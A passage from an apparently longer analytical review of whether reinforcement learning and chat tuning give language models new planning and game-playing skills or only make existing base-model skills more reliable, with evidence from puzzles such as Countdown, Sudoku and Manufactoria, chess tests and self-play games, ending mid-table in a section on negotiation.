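Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 probably came from training in reasoning. That is plausible, but the two models may also differ in pretraining, the same problem that undermines the comparison of davinci with text-davinci-002. A search found no matched base scores from 2025 or 2026 on Blocksworld, ACPBench or similar tests, though some may exist. DeepSeek-R1 was trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base and both are public, so anyone with the hardware could test a large matched pair. Running V3-Base on the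 same 360 problems, with several prompts and many attempts at each, would provide much better evidence than GPT-3's six correct answers of how well today's base models can plan.

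## Reading the results on puzzles, before and after reinforcement learning

In Countdown, a puzzle from a television game show, the player combines a few given numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing to reach a target. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

A player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 by working backward. Since 32 is 8 × 4, the player needs to make 8 from the other three numbers, and 30 − 25 + 3 does that. 25 + 3 + 4 also makes 32, but it leaves out the 30. If the rules require every number, a player who tries this first has to notice the omission and try something else.

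The solution takes three operations. At each step, the player picks two numbers and replaces them with their sum, their product, one of two differences or one of two quotients. That allows 3,888 sequences. Five of them reach 32, and all five make 8 first. A program that chooses at random would solve this puzzle about once in 780 attempts.

### Four habits that predict improvement

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used reinforcement learning to train two base models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown. Both models have about 3 billion parameters, started with similarly low scores and were trained for 250 steps. After about 30 steps, Qwen began to write much longer answers and solve more puzzles. By the end of training, Qwen scored about 60% and Llama about 30%.

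To explain the gap, Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for four habits in the models' written reasoning.

| Habit | What the model writes | On the puzzle above |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A check of a result against the rules or the target | 25 + 3 + 4 is 32, but the 30 is unused |
| Backtracking | A decision to drop a failed approach and try another | That fails, so start with 30 − 25 |
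| Subgoal setting | An intermediate result to aim for | First make 8 |
| Backward chaining | Reasoning from the target to the given numbers | 32 is 8 × 4 |

Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen base model showed all four habits more often than the Llama base model. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B showed them more often than the small Llama, but it still rarely backtracked. Reinforcement learning has little backtracking to strengthen in a model that rarely backtracks. During training, Qwen's score rose as it verified and backtracked more, while Llama did little of either throughout.

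Two models from different companies differ in many ways, so the comparison alone would be weak evidence. Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed Llama's habits directly, by fine-tuning it on Countdown solutions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet displayed chosen habits. They then repeated the reinforcement learning. When the examples included backtracking, Llama improved as much as Qwen or more. It did equally well when every example ended in a wrong answer, so it can't have gained by learning correct solutions. Fine-tuning on filler text of the same length left Llama at 30% to 35%, which rules out longer answers as the cause.

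They also asked whether a model could learn the habits from pretraining. Verification and backtracking were rare in 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text. They then continued pretraining one copy of Llama on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text selected for the four habits, and a second copy on text selected for their absence. After reinforcement learning, the first copy matched Qwen and the second improved little.

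A small amount of the right text can prepare a base model for reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether ordinary web text would be enough, because a Qwen model had rewritten both sets of documents as a question, a train of thought and an answer, and the selected documents were unusual to begin with. Qwen's original advantage may also come from synthetic text, since Alibaba's pretraining data included answers written by instruction-tuned models.

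### Zebra puzzles and Sudoku

A Zebra puzzle gives clues about a row of houses, such as who lives next to whom and who owns which pet. The solver has to work out the details of every house. An arrangement that satisfies the early clues can contradict a later one, so a solver who guesses often has to backtrack.

In their cross-domain study, Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models on 92,000 problems, including Zebra puzzles, from mathematics, code, science, logic and two other areas. They called the resulting models Guru. For comparison, they tested models that other groups had trained from the same bases, mostly on mathematics. The scores below are averages over 200 new Zebra puzzles with four attempts each, and partly correct answers earned partial credit.

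| Reinforcement learning on | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Six areas, including Zebra puzzles (Guru) | 39.4 | 45.2 |
| Mathematics (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mathematics (SimpleRL) | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Cheng and colleagues compared the two Guru models with their base models using pass@k curves. Both Guru models solved Zebra puzzles that their base models did not solve in the same number of attempts. The 7B Guru model stopped improving after about 32 attempts, while the 32B one was still improving at the end of the curve. On AIME, the American maths competition, the 7B base model caught up with Guru at 64 attempts, but the 32B base model never did.

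They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly draws out existing skill in areas common in pretraining data, such as mathematics, and is more likely to teach new skill in rare ones. Consistent with this, they also found that mathematics scores rose after training on almost any of the six areas, whereas logic scores rose much less unless the training included logic.

The very low scores of the mathematics models complicate this reading. If the test gave partial credit for each correct entry in the grid, random entries in a puzzle with ten houses would earn about 10%, so a score near 1% suggests that the models had trouble with the answer format. The Qwen base models may have had the same trouble, in which case some of Guru's lead comes from formatting its answers correctly. Guru was also trained on Zebra puzzles, so its score doesn't show that it got better at puzzles in general.

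For Sudoku, the closest evidence comes from models that were already instruction-tuned. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct a "base model". Before further training, this model solved 0.4% of Countdown puzzles with four to six numbers and no Sudoku puzzles with 30 to 60 empty cells.

Reinforcement learning alone did not help on Sudoku. An answer in the right format earned 0.1 points, and a correct one earned another 0.9. The average reward stayed at 0.1. The model learned the format but apparently never found a correct answer to learn from.

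Cai and colleagues then wrote a search program that solved puzzles and recorded its steps. They inserted a chosen number of wrong turns into each recorded solution, with a return to the last good position after every wrong turn. After fine-tuning on these solutions and then reinforcement learning, the models scored as follows, in per cent.

| Wrong turns per example | Sudoku, 3B | Sudoku, 7B | Countdown, 3B | Countdown, 7B |
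|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 11.8 | 38.9 | 38.6 |
| One | 0.0 | 20.8 | 69.7 | 59.4 |
| Five (Sudoku) or two (Countdown) | 28.9 | 32.1 | 60.8 | 57.7 |
| Ten (Sudoku) or three (Countdown) | 0.0 | 28.0 | 32.4 | 31.4 |

The harder puzzle needed more examples of recovery. The two zeros for the 3B model look like training runs that collapsed, so the exact best number of wrong turns is uncertain. The models also learned how to solve Sudoku from the search program, so the final scores are weak evidence about pretraining. A base model's Sudoku scores before and after plain reinforcement learning would be more useful.

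### When the base model catches up

The best-known argument that reinforcement learning adds no new skill comes from Yue and colleagues. In mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 base models with versions trained directly from them by reinforcement learning. Both versions received the same prompt, without solved examples. The RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt each, but the base models overtook them on all six tests as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, the 32B base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

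Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base models assigned to the RL-trained models' solutions. It was already fairly high, so the training had apparently selected among existing lines of reasoning. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, however, extended the range of problems a model could solve. Their code and image tests started from models that had already had some post-training, so only the mathematics results compare true base models with RL-trained ones.

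Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 often falls but dispute what the fall means. During training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1 in 8, and at that rate the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about one in 700 trillion. Further training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it can narrow the model's range of answers and make it stop solving other problems. The overall pass@256 can therefore fall even if the model solves some new problems.

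They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B themselves, on competition problems for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, its average pass@1 on Minerva and another difficult test rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved.

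In another experiment, Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 on the difficult tests rose above the base model's. This is good evidence that the usual decline is avoidable, but weaker evidence that the model gained new skills. With no correct attempts to reward, such training can only make wrong answers less likely, which may shift probability to correct answers that the base model already gave, but rarely. A model could fail a problem 256 times and still have a success rate of about 1% on it.

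The length of training may matter too. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training narrows what a model can solve and that prolonged training can widen it. Cheng and colleagues saw something similar in Guru-7B, whose success when given many attempts fell sharply for 160 steps and then slowly rose.

But longer training doesn't always have this effect. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, with 256 attempts per problem at each checkpoint. On 675 olympiad problems, the model had gained 13 and lost 22 after 30 steps, and had gained 5 and lost 61 after 300 steps.

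### ProRL and Manufactoria

Supporters of the opposite view often cite ProRL, a much longer reinforcement-learning run by Nvidia on a 1.5B model. Its training included Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, compared the trained model with its starting model, giving each up to 16,384 attempts per puzzle.

| Puzzle | One attempt (start, ProRL) | Many attempts (start, ProRL) |
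|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard version | 12%, 96% | 100%, 100% (2,048 attempts) |
| Counting animals' legs | 4%, 28% | 40%, 30% (1,024 attempts) |
| Boxnet, one-dimensional ARC and 20-point graph colouring | The starting model rarely succeeds | ProRL stays ahead at the largest number tested |

In graph colouring, the solver colours the points of a network so that no two linked points match. On the hard version, success was rare before ProRL and almost certain after it, but the starting model could solve every puzzle given enough attempts. On leg counting, the model did better after ProRL when given one attempt, but worse when given a thousand.

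Boxnet is the most relevant of the three puzzles where ProRL kept its lead, because it is a planning task in which the solver directs several agents to move boxes to targets of the same colour. The answer must be a strictly formatted list, and ProRL's training had included this format. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and had their scoring program repair common formatting errors, so formatting probably doesn't explain all of the remaining lead. They suggest that the starting model could do parts of these tasks but seldom got every part right in one answer.

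Across 3,404 questions in mathematics, science, code and other subjects, a later version of ProRL solved 48 that the starting model never solved, and failed 175 that the starting model solved. Some of these differences are due to chance. If a model solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, and we run it twice with 8,192 attempts each, nearly half the time one run will solve the problem and the other won't. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain a ratio of 48 to 175.

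ProRL also provides little evidence about pretraining, because it started from a model that had already been fine-tuned rather than from a base model. DeepSeek had fine-tuned that model on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with RL.

A more dramatic example is Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured symbols. The factory can remove the symbol at the front of the tape, route the robot according to that symbol's colour, and add a symbol at the end. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) turned the game into a small programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining, and wrote new puzzles for it. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept every tape containing a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue, and reject all others.

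Before training, the model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in this family with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary pass-or-fail rewards did not help, so Sun and colleagues began with partial credit for each tape that a factory sorted correctly. Partial credit soon stopped helping, with fewer than one attempt in 10,000 fully correct, but it improved the model enough for pass-or-fail rewards to start working. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Then the success rate rose abruptly, and the trained model solved all 100 test puzzles.

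On a harder family of puzzles, the model never produced a fully correct factory, even with partial credit. Practice on other puzzles could replace the partial credit only if those puzzles required a related skill. Puzzles about matching colour patterns prepared the model for the target family, while equally difficult puzzles that treated colours as binary digits did not.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to master puzzles it had seemed unable to solve. But the starting model was the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, so the result doesn't test a base model. Instruction tuning might have supplied skills that reinforcement learning then combined, or it might have suppressed solutions that the base model would occasionally have found. Running Qwen3-4B-Base on the same 100 puzzles, with a suitable prompt, would help distinguish these possibilities.

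### Changing a few of the base model's words

Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) looked most closely at what reinforcement learning changes. Their study used competition mathematics, so applying its results to puzzles or planning is an extrapolation. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning, then tested both the original and trained models on 120 AIME problems, with 16 attempts at each. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

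Reinforcement learning had also changed how the model wrote. Its answers were twice as long, at about 6,500 tokens. They consistently opened with "Alright, I have this problem", whereas the base model's openings had nearly all been different. The word "Wait" appeared about six times per answer, up from once in every three answers.

To see which differences mattered, Zhang and colleagues combined the two models during text generation. At each position, the program gave both models the text so far and compared their most likely next tokens. If the tokens matched, the program sampled from the base model as usual. If they differed, it used the RL-trained model's choice. The tokens differed at about 4% of positions.

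| Method | Pass@1 | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, first word "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice at each disagreement | 14.7% | 51% |
| RL-trained model's choice at each disagreement | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| RL-trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The 90.5% figure has a 95% interval of 77% to 109%. On an easier mathematics test, the same method recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for three matched pairs, one of them based on Llama.

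The changes made up 4% of the text, or about 250 tokens in an average answer, and each one affected everything the base model wrote after it. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the changes were ordinary word choices, while openings and pauses such as "Wait" made up under 3%. The base model wrote the rest of the text, and it solved nearly twice as many problems with the changes as without them.

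The effect of "Alright" is easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues cite other work that describes the word as a cue from Qwen3's training data. It may lead the model to write as if it were continuing a document of careful reasoning. If so, about a third of the gain was available without changing the weights. Part of the effect may also come from getting the model past Qwen's chat template, which Zhang and colleagues used throughout. The base model sometimes continued the template instead of starting on the problem.

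Forcing the base model to write "Wait", however, cut pass@1 to 4.5% when the word was placed at fixed points chosen from where the two models tended to differ, and to 0.3% when it followed an "Alright" opening. A pause helps when there is a mistake to find, but it can disrupt reasoning that was going well. This suggests that the skill lies in knowing when to stop and check, and it agrees with the Countdown results, where backtracking was useful as part of a search.

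Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning just makes the base model favour its own most probable answers. Power sampling favours those answers without training. It raises the probability of each whole answer to a power, here the fourth, and rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose a base model starts an answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, six continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 10%. After B, there is only one continuation, so that answer has a probability of 40%. Power sampling picks the B answer about 98% of the time because it is by far the most probable complete answer. Lowering the temperature to 0.25, which sharpens each token separately, would pick A 84% of the time. Since nobody can list every possible answer, power sampling in practice approximates these probabilities by repeatedly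 rewriting parts of an answer and deciding whether to keep each change.

On the easier mathematics test, power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the RL-trained model scored 84.4%. On AIME, it did not consistently improve either the 4B or the 8B base model, and the 8B model did slightly worse than with ordinary sampling. The share of answers that never reached a final result rose from 12% to 22%, and more answers ended in repetition. On hard problems, the base model's most probable answer is often wrong. These results cover only one set of settings with a limit of 8,192 tokens, so they don't rule out other ways of sharpening a base model.

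At 256 attempts, Zhang and colleagues reproduced the pattern Yue and colleagues had reported, with the base model solving 61.6% of the problems and the RL-trained model 61.4%. The combined method solved 67.5%. Its lead over the RL-trained model is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over the base model could be. It therefore seems possible to get the better decisions that come with reinforcement learning while avoiding at least some of the loss of variety.

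It is harder to say whether those decisions are new. The base model's uncertainty predicted very well where the two models would differ most, so in a sense it already marked the difficult points. But the base model didn't reliably produce the right text there. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish that reinforcement learning created lines of reasoning unavailable to the base model.

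### New skills and more reliable old ones

Under ordinary sampling, a language model gives every token some probability, so with enough attempts it would eventually write any plan. Yue and colleagues point out that a program that picked tokens at random would too. A useful definition of what a base model can produce therefore has to limit the number of attempts, and any limit is partly arbitrary.

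The limit on attempts is especially important for long plans. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It will complete about one plan in a million. If reinforcement learning raises the rate per step to 95%, the model will complete 36% of its plans. A tester who allows 1,000 attempts per problem would see the score rise from almost zero to a high level and might call this a new skill, although the base model could already take every step.

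I would count a gain as an existing skill made more reliable if the base model already chose the right next action well above chance and could finish shorter versions of the same problem. That would still be important, because a plan that works once in a million attempts is useless. A gain looks more like a new skill if the base model was at chance on the individual steps, even with a good prompt and corrected formatting, and the trained model can solve new problems with different names and sizes.

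By this standard the Manufactoria case is unclear. Partial credit gave the model something to learn from at the start, which means it could already build factories that sorted some tapes correctly. But that may not require skill, because a factory that rejects every robot also sorts some tapes correctly.

A model that fails all 16,384 attempts in a test could still have a success rate of about one in 5,500. Training can also involve far more attempts than testing does. Sun and colleagues tested their starting model with 12,800 attempts, but made 768 attempts in each training step, or about 346,000 over the 450 steps before the sudden improvement. If the starting model's success rate were one in 100,000, there would be about an 88% chance of seeing no successes in 12,800 attempts, while 346,000 attempts would produce three or four on average.

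Successes can also mislead, since some may be lucky guesses. The random program that solves the opening Countdown puzzle once in 780 attempts has a pass@1,024 of 73%. Longer puzzles are harder to solve by luck, but the base model may never solve them, and then more attempts can't show whether it lacks the skill or has it but uses it unreliably.

Testers who have the weights can get around part of this problem by giving the base model a correct plan and reading the probability it assigns to each token. Multiplying these gives the chance that the model would produce that exact plan, even if it is one in a billion. This is a lower limit on the model's success rate, because other plans or wordings might also be correct. In Blocksworld, with fixed wording and few shortest plans, a tester could add up the probabilities of all the shortest plans. The token probabilities would also show whether the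 base model is slightly unsure at every step or goes wrong at one particular decision.

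## Reading the results on chess and other board and card games

Chess is a good test of what a model can learn about strategy from text. Players have published billions of games as plain lists of moves, so a model that predicts the next token of a game record is predicting a move. A program can check whether a move is legal, and a chess engine can serve as an opponent of known strength.

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them, counting a draw as half a win. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) rates a model on the same scale. If the model scores an average of *S* against an opponent rated *R*, its rating is *R + 400 × log₁₀(S/(1 − S))*, so a score of 28% against an engine set to 2000 gives a rating of about 1836. The margin of error is about 50 points after 200 games. Ratings from different tests are only roughly comparable,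 because engine ratings don't match human ones exactly.

A network can learn to play chess respectably just by imitating human games. Badanin trained a network with 210 million parameters to predict moves in 1.07 billion games between players rated at least 1800. It reached 1837 Elo against a weakened version of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, without searching ahead or receiving any reward for winning. A general language model has to learn much more than chess, which may be a tiny part of the web text it trains on.

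### Legal moves and good moves

Small error rates add up over a chess game, as they do over a long plan. A model that makes an illegal move once in 20 tries finishes only 13% of 40-move games without one, even if its other moves are good.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, separated the two skills experimentally. They trained chess models on game records but excluded replies to check from the loss, so the models read those replies without being trained to predict them. When the king was in check, one such model put 48% of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a normally trained model. But when there were at least two legal replies, its most probable legal reply matched the move played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the normal model and 30% by chance.

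Marosi and Antal then put the missing replies back into the loss. Training on the first million tokens, under 1% of what a new model needed to learn the skill, moved a third of the probability away from the moves that ignored the check but didn't change the ranking of the legal replies. Light post-training could likewise make a base model play far more legal moves without improving its choice among them.

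Testers handle illegal moves in different ways. Badanin's program considers only legal moves, so its rating measures only how well the model chooses among them. Listing the legal moves in the prompt helps less, because the model can still choose an illegal one. In *ChessArena* (2025), a version of Qwen3-8B tuned on chess chose a legal move 97% of the time with the list and 66% without it.

### The surprise of 2023

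In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and users soon reported that it played chess at about 1800 Elo when they gave it the moves so far and let it continue. Chat models such as GPT-4 had kept making illegal moves. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, connected gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to Lichess, an online chess site, and prompted it with a game record whose header named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players. The model made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand moves of play.

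Carlini stresses that the model was predicting text, not trying to win. When White opened with the Bongcloud, a joke opening that brings the king out on the second move, the model brought its king out too. This is a terrible reply, but people tend to play it in such games. Carlini also gave the model puzzle positions with two histories, the real game and an absurd but legal series of moves that led to the same position. The model did about half as well with the absurd history. It may have predicted weaker moves because the earlier moves looked like those of weak players, or it may have failed to keep track of the board.

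In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher (2023) ran a larger test and estimated the model's rating at about 1750 Elo. Of 439 games against Stockfish from normal openings, 70 (16%) ended in an illegal move. The endings Acher lists can be grouped as follows.

| What the model wrote | Games |
|---|---|
| "1-0" or "1-", the notation for a win by White | 53 |
| A pawn promotion without the letter for the new piece | 6 |
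| The start of a comment | 5 |
| An ordinary move that was impossible on the board | 6 |

Only six games, or 1.4%, ended because the model tried to move a piece in a way the position didn't allow. The promotions were probably incomplete because Acher limited each answer to five or six tokens. Almost all the "1-0" answers came when the model was playing Black, and Stockfish rated White as clearly winning in 44 of the 48 cases that Acher analysed. The headers in Acher's prompts also listed the result as a win for White, so "1-0" was a natural continuation. Carlini's header listed a draw, which may be why the problem didn't appear there.

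Acher also tested text-davinci-003, an older instruction-tuned model, which made an illegal move in 72 of 73 games. Most of these illegal moves were real failures to follow the board, and the games lasted 12 moves on average. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, both chat models, were much less reliable than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Acher took this as solid evidence that chat training makes a model worse at chess. But Acher also prompted the chat models differently, telling them to play like a grandmaster and putting each move in a separate message.

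The model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was instruction-tuned, although some early reports credited its success to a "pure completion model", which makes it sound like a base model. Neither Carlini nor Acher tested the base model behind it. Its 1750 Elo shows that a model can still play well after instruction tuning, but not how well its base model played.

### Dynomight's tests of other models

In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight tested 13 language models against Stockfish at its lowest setting. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did well. In *rauno's shortform*, a forum thread about the results, rauno points out that the open base models and their tuned versions differed much less than OpenAI's models did.

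Dynomight's program restricted the open models to legal moves, so they must have lost by choosing badly among those moves, at least with the prompt used. According to a passage quoted in the comments on Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), OpenAI's closed models instead got up to ten tries, after which the program picked a legal move at random. The prompt told every model that it was a grandmaster and asked for its next move. A contributor to rauno's thread objected that this is the wrong way to test a base model, which should receive a game record to continue.

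*OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) describes two prompt changes from Dynomight's follow-up that made the chat model GPT-4o almost as good at chess as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. One was to include three examples, each with a game so far and a suitable next move. The other was to have GPT-4o repeat all the earlier moves before adding its own. With both changes, GPT-4o won one game that Dynomight published on Lichess (2024).

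Repeating the moves probably helped because it recreated the kind of document found in GPT-4o's pretraining data. GPT-4o wrote out an ordinary game record before giving its own move, so that move was the next token in the record. The examples would have shown which format to use.

### More chess, chat tuning or the prompt

These results have three main explanations. OpenAI may have trained its models on more chess, chat tuning may have damaged the skill, or the chat format may have hidden it.

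| Observation | More chess in training | Damage from chat tuning | Prompt format |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct plays well and text-davinci-003 doesn't | Could explain it | Can't, as neither is a chat model | Can't, as both continued game records |
| Open base models play badly | Could explain it | Can't | Could explain part of it, as the prompt was an instruction |
| GPT-4 often loses through illegal moves | Can't, if its data was similar | Could explain it | Could explain it |
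| GPT-4o plays much better with examples and repeated moves | Can't | Can't, unless the damage is reversible | Could explain it |

There is strong but indirect evidence that training data explains why gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct plays chess better than text-davinci-003 and the open models. According to an OpenAI paper quoted by Willison, GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, but only those between players rated at least 1800. If gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on similar data, that would explain its advantage. However, OpenAI's statement covers only GPT-4, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and text-davinci-003 may also differ in other ways.

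Dynomight also suggested that the models' architectures might matter. Badanin's results make architecture less likely to be the main reason, since the network tested has much the same design as Meta's Llama models and plays at about 1800 Elo after training on enough games.

Prompt format probably explains much of the gap between OpenAI's chat models and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. GPT-4o couldn't have recovered so easily if chat tuning had erased its knowledge of chess. Earlier experiments with ChatGPT also support this explanation. The forum post *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT, known for absurd illegal moves, played at around 1000 Elo once the user sent the whole game with every turn. Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily remove the effect of format. In another post, *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, ChatGPT-3.5 played at very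 different levels with two kinds of prompt even after fine-tuning.

These explanations can all be partly right. A model needs enough chess in its training text to learn the game, and then a prompt that leads it to use what it learned. Comparing base models with their chat-tuned versions would help show whether chat tuning also does lasting damage.

### Matched pairs on chess

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *ChessGPT*, made a suitable pair of models. They continued pretraining RedPajama 3B, a small open base model, on chess games, puzzles, annotations and websites to produce ChessGPT-Base. They then fine-tuned it on chess-related and general conversations to produce ChessGPT-Chat.

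In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) tested all three on 600 positions from 300 puzzles that require checkmate in one, two or three moves. The table shows the percentage of positions where the model found a correct move and the percentage where it produced any legal move.

| Model | Correct, one attempt | Correct, ten attempts | Legal, one attempt | Legal, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
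| RedPajama 3B | 1.2 | 2.0 | 19.3 | 50.8 |
| ChessGPT-Base | 27.9 | 58.7 | 83.7 | 99.5 |
| ChessGPT-Chat | 21.3 | 38.0 | 76.3 | 94.8 |

Training on chess text made a large difference, which supports the training-data explanation. Chat tuning then lowered every score, and illegal moves account for part of the drop. When ChessGPT-Base made a legal move on a single attempt, it was right about 33% of the time. At that rate, ChessGPT-Chat would have scored about 25% overall, but it scored 21.3%, which suggests that it also chose slightly worse among legal moves.

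The gap in correct moves grew from 7 points with one attempt to 21 with ten. Illegal moves can't explain this wider gap, since both models almost always found a legal move within ten attempts. Chat tuning seems to have made ChessGPT-Chat repeat the same wrong moves more often, much as reinforcement learning can narrow a model's range of answers in mathematics. This is the best evidence here that chat tuning does damage, but it comes from one small model, and a different prompt might close some of the gap.

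Tang also allowed up to ten tries per position, with a program rejecting bad moves and explaining why. With this help, RedPajama, which had no special chess training, found the right move in 21.2% of positions. Guessing could do as well, so this result doesn't show that the model has hidden chess skill. If a position has 35 legal moves and one is correct, ten different legal guesses will include it 29% of the time.

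In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared three pairs of ordinary models. In one test, the model had to pick the better of two moves, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.8 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.7 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.7 | 52.4 |

The instruction-tuned models scored up to 40 points higher than the base models, but still barely above chance. The base models scored below chance, which again suggests unusable answers, so instruction tuning probably fixed the format and taught little or no chess. On a second test, where the model had to write out the position after one to five moves, all six models scored 0%.

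Hwang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. The prompt listed the legal moves, and in the version of the training that worked better, a chess network scored each move the model chose. The models levelled off at solving 25% to 30% of the puzzles, while players rated 1800 solve about 66%. Training the models to imitate 1,000 examples of chess reasoning from OpenAI's o3 before the reinforcement learning did not raise this level. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little chess in pretraining. This fits the rest of the evidence, but they didn't test it by adding chess to the pretraining data.

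### Tic-tac-toe, poker and negotiation

Smaller games have simpler rules, so knowledge of the game should matter less. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-4B-Base learned tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game by playing against itself. Kuhn poker has three cards. Each player gets one and can bet, check, call or fold. In the negotiation game, two players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold. They value the goods differently, so some trades benefit both, but only the player whose holdings gain more value wins.

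One copy of the model played both sides and was rewarded only for the result, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The prompt described the game and the current position in words, including past actions where a player needed them. The model had to write its reasoning and then an action in a marked format. Training lasted 400 steps, with 128 samples per step.

Liu and colleagues then tested the model against Gemini-2.0-Flash, a post-trained Google model. They also tested it on larger versions of each game, which it hadn't practised. The figures are win rates in per cent.

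| Game | Random player | Base model | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, 3×3 | 24.5 | 17.5 | 46.9 | 54.3 |
| Tic-tac-toe, 5×5 | – | 5.5 | 17.8 | 27.3 |
| Kuhn poker, 3 cards | 31.3 | 21.5 | 43.6 | 53.9 |
| Kuhn poker, 5 cards | – | 21.9 | 28.6 | 50.1 |
| Negotiation, 5 resources | 8.2 | 15.6 | 26.7 | 33.2 |
| Negotiation, 8 resources | – | 5.5 | 8.7 | 31.0 |

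The expert games were 25,000 wins by Qwen3-32B, a larger post-trained model. Imitating them helped on the original games but much less on the larger poker and negotiation games. Self-play kept most of its benefit on those larger games, so the model trained that way had learned more than a set of memorised moves.

However, the wins don't show mastery. A player who makes no mistakes can't lose at ordinary tic-tac-toe, so Gemini must have made many to lose 54% of the time. An instruction-tuned model that Liu and colleagues don't name scored 52.7% at tic-tac-toe, 48.5% at poker and 46.2% at negotiation. It did about as well as the self-play model at the first two games and clearly better at negotiation.

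The base model did worse than a random player at both tic-tac-toe and poker, which suggests that it often lost through invalid answers. Liu and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but their data on game length suggest it was common. Before training, games lasted 1.69 moves on average. A win at tic-tac-toe takes at least five moves, and a hand of Kuhn poker takes at least two, so many games must have stopped early. The base model also wrote about 4,000 tokens per move, twice as many as after training.

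A separate set of results, recorded during training, gives a rough idea of how much of the improvement came from fixing this.

| Training step | Average moves per game | Average win rate against Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.69 | 12.5% |
| 128 | 7.63 | 28.5% |
| 256 | 8.47 | 51.8% |
| 400 | 9.55 | 67.4% |

By step 128, games had already reached most of their final length, so the model had presumably learned to give valid answers most of the time. The win rate had risen by 16 points by then and rose another 39 afterward, which suggests that most of the gain came from better play. But these win rates appear to come from only about 16 games of each kind, and they differ from the main results. In negotiation, for instance, the final model won 56.3% here and 33.2% in the main test.

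The base model's scores of 17.5%, 21.5% and 15.6% are therefore poor estimates of how much strategy it had learned from text. A fairer test would give it a few complete games in plain text and let it choose only among legal actions, as Dynomight did with the open chess models. If it still played no better than a random player, poor strategy would be a much more likely explanation.

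## Reading the results on negotiation and repeated games

SPIRAL scored its negotiation game by wins, but a tester can also use a negotiation to measure how well a model predicts people. Even a single offer can show that winning and predicting people are different skills.

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $100. It is the last round, Alice offers Bob $10, and both get nothing if Bob refuses. Suppose also that 30% of people in Bob's place accept, while the rest would sooner lose $10 than take an insulting offer. Two models play Bob:

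| | Probability of accepting | Average earnings as Bob | Error as a prediction of people |
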